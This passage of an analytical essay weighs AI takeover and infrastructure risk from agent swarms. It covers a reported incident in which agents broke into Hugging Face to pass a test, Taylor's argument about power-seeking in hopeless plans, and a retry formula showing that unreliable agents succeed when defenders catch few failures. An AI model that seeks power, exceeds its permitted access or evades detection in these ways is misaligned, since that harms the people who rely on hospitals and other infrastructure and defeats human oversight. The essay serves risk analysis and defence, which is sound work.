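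Today's agents cannot spread as easily as the worm, which was tiny and ran on the machines it infected. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter and needs specialised chips, so it can send commands to a hospital's computers but cannot run on them. Shutting down the data centre where it runs therefore ends the attack, unless it has left ordinary malware behind or copied itself to other suitable chips. Smaller models that anyone can download are easier to move but less capable.

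### Dangerous steps in hopeless plans

*Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) argues that an AI system might try to take over even with no reasonable chance of winning. Many arguments about AI takeover assume that a system would wait until it had such a chance, which is mildly reassuring because weaker systems would then not try. But a model could be very good at hacking, where it can check each result, and very bad at judging whether a particular hack brings it closer to power. It might then carry out dangerous actions successfully as part of a plan that could never work.

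Suppose an agent values taking power 100 times as much as it values avoiding failure. If it calculated correctly, it would wait until its chance of success reached about 1%. But if the true chance is one in a million and the agent estimates it at 5%, it goes ahead. The plan fails, and the systems it broke into or switched off stay damaged until someone repairs them. The risk grows with the number of agents. If one agent in 10,000 misjudges its chances this badly, a company that runs 10,000 agents has a 63% chance of having at least one that does.

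Taylor also has to explain why a model would seek power when power doesn't help it reach any other goal. He points to reinforcement learning and to "persona selection", the idea that training brings out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate from text. Power-seeking could be part of such a character. This is the more speculative half of his argument, since the agents in July were trying to pass a test.

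The other half fits the events of July fairly well. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get past a check that did not exist. Each technical step worked, but the plan as a whole had no point. Taylor expects a period of risk from failures like this well before any system could rationally hope to take over. He recommends more work on option control, which means restricting what a system can do instead of relying only on shaping its goals.

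### What a larger swarm adds

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, doubts that adding agents can make up for limited ability on hard problems. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that running more agents in parallel mostly makes the work faster. On harder problems, the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, so even billions of copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs. He cites OpenAI data in which token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 60%.

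Toby Ord has put a number on the diminishing returns, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance, so it could finish in half the time. In general, multiplying the number of agents by *k* is worth as much as multiplying one agent's tokens by:

$$k^{\lambda}$$

For a tenfold increase, Ord gets a value between 3 and 5, which puts *λ* between about 0.5 and 0.7. If *λ* stayed in that range up to a million agents, they would be worth one agent with between 700 and 16,000 times as many tokens, which is far less than a million times as many but still a large gain over a single agent.

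OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem shows how much such a gain can matter. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, says the swarm had about 10,000 agents, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says it took 88 hours. By Ord's formula, a single agent would have needed between ten months and six years. Few people would have kept a single agent running for six years, so the swarm mattered even if all it did was save time.

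Naam and Ord agree that returns diminish but disagree about what this means for an intelligence explosion. Naam finds the measured gains far lower than those assumed in models of such an explosion. Ord had hoped that *λ* would be low enough to make one less likely, but concluded that it was not. Both extrapolate from much smaller swarms, so neither has strong evidence about a million agents.

The structure of a task matters as much as the number of agents working on it. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, where each step can start only after certain earlier ones are finished. If a task has 100 equal steps and the longest chain of dependent steps is 20 steps long, no number of agents can finish it more than five times faster than one agent. Planning a long campaign against a government probably involves long chains, but trying stolen passwords on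 a million accounts involves none, so a thousand agents can get through a thousand times as much of that work as one.

Naam's argument is therefore a better objection to collective superintelligence than to the claim that persistence alone can make language models dangerous. A swarm that can't come up with new theories of physics could still attack every poorly protected hospital in a country in the same week.

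Groups might also gain abilities that their members lack. *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1986 theory that minds arise from many small processes, none of which needs to think. Minsky added that the processes must be joined "in certain very special ways". A shared message board was apparently enough for a break-in, but that does little to show that it could produce a mind.

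### Whether unreliability protects people

A more practical reason for calm is that agents make too many mistakes to take over anything. A takeover would involve many steps, and a single visible failure might alert people who could stop it. The formula for an intruder who retries until someone notices can test this. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and defenders catch a fraction *d* of the failures, the chance of completing 20 such steps is:

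$$\left(\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}\right)^{20}$$

| Success per attempt | Defenders catch 1% of failures | 10% of failures | 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 80% | 34% |
| 50% | 82% | 15% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 18% | 0.0003% | Practically zero |

An agent's unreliability gives people strong protection if someone is watching, but almost none otherwise. An agent that fails half the time still completes the plan in four cases out of five if defenders miss 99% of its failures. The formula also assumes that the agents know which steps to take, notice their own failures and can retry any step after an uncaught failure. Real takeover plans would probably include steps that offer only one chance, such as winning over a general, so the table overstates the agents' chances of success.

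Mistakes also cause damage. An agent that tries to gain control of a water company's pumps and fails may leave them switched off. Poor reliability therefore makes a successful takeover less likely but accidents more likely.

### Defenders with the same agents

Defenders can use tireless agents too, and they have some advantages. They can read their own source code, test it without setting off alarms, and fix a flaw for every customer at once. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and attackers have a 10% chance of finding each one. If the defenders repair 90% of the flaws first, the attackers will find one of the remaining ten on average. If the defenders repair 99%, the average falls to 0.1.

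Finding a flaw is only part of repairing it. Somebody also has to install the new version, and hospitals and factories often run equipment that nobody has updated for years. Agents help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but staff and budgets still limit how quickly organisations can install updates, which favours attackers for as long as old systems remain in use.

Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that defending critical infrastructure requires giving many people access to capable AI, and that concentrating it in a few hands is the greatest risk. The software engineer Ian Duncan shares Naam's concern about concentration. In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), he worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about cheap AI-powered hacking of brittle infrastructure, and about a handful of companies using the fear of AI to deny everyone else access.

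The management scholar Tom Davenport wants to outlaw large swarms instead. He thinks people can keep track of perhaps ten agents at most. A ban would have stopped OpenAI's July test, since a company of that size would probably obey the law. But criminals would not, and a strict ban would also deprive defenders of swarms. Defenders would lose less under a limit on unsupervised swarms with internet access, though this would depend on sandboxes that contain the agents.

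### Expecting damage without an explosion

None of this requires a belief in superintelligence. Cal Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale but still expects reckless experiments with agents to do harm. He and Duncan largely agree that the danger comes from people who connect skilled but unreliable software to fragile systems. This position is consistent, and the July attack supports it. It is weaker if taken to mean that the harm must stay small, because an attack's damage depends on its target as well as on the attacker's intelligence.

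In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) writes that almost every AI safety discussion he hears is about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and whether to slow progress to prevent this. He increasingly doubts that this is the right focus.

He has a point about the harms that agents with present abilities could cause. Pausing the training of new models would do nothing about agents that are already running, and better sandboxes, faster repairs and limits on access would help whether or not an intelligence explosion happens. But an explosion matters a great deal to the risk of a takeover, because it would bring more capable systems sooner and leave people less time to notice problems and respond. A defence that works against present agents might be useless against their successors a year later.

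### Grading harms by the ability they need

| Harm | What it seems to require | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Local damage to one organisation, repairable within weeks | Professional hacking skill, a few days of running time and poor containment | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Large-scale disruption of many organisations or an essential service | A flaw in widely used software, and attacks that spread faster than repairs | The Morris worm, which had human authorship and no intelligence of its own |
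| Lasting loss of human control | Something like human ability at most remote work, coordination among very many copies, and servers that people cannot shut down | None |

Agents have already done local damage without a human attacker behind them. How often this happens will depend mostly on how carefully companies contain them.

A program does not need to be intelligent to cause large-scale disruption, but so far skilled people have had to write it. The worst case came in 2017, when Russian military intelligence released NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread around the world and, by a White House estimate, caused about $10 billion of damage. AI agents that can find flaws and write code to exploit them could take over this expert work. But the best models made little progress against the simulated industrial control system in the UK AI Security Institute's March tests, so switching off a power grid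 appears much harder for them than stealing files from an office network. Models have improved in the nine months since those tests.

Disruption on this scale could still kill many people. Universities could disconnect from the internet for days in 1988, but a modern hospital or payment system cannot do so without serious harm. Current agents might therefore already be able to cause a disaster in the ordinary sense, if the target is fragile enough.

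A lasting loss of control would be much harder to bring about, because it would have to survive everything people did to reverse it. They could cut power to data centres, replace infected machines and go back to older methods for a while. An AI population that outlasted this would need income, physical protection and human allies for years, and it would have to adapt as its opponents did. That takes judgement in unfamiliar situations where no automatic test exists, which is where today's agents are weakest. Running more copies would not provide that judgement if they all made the same mistakes. But ordinary people have this kind of judgement, so models could acquire it without ever becoming superintelligent.
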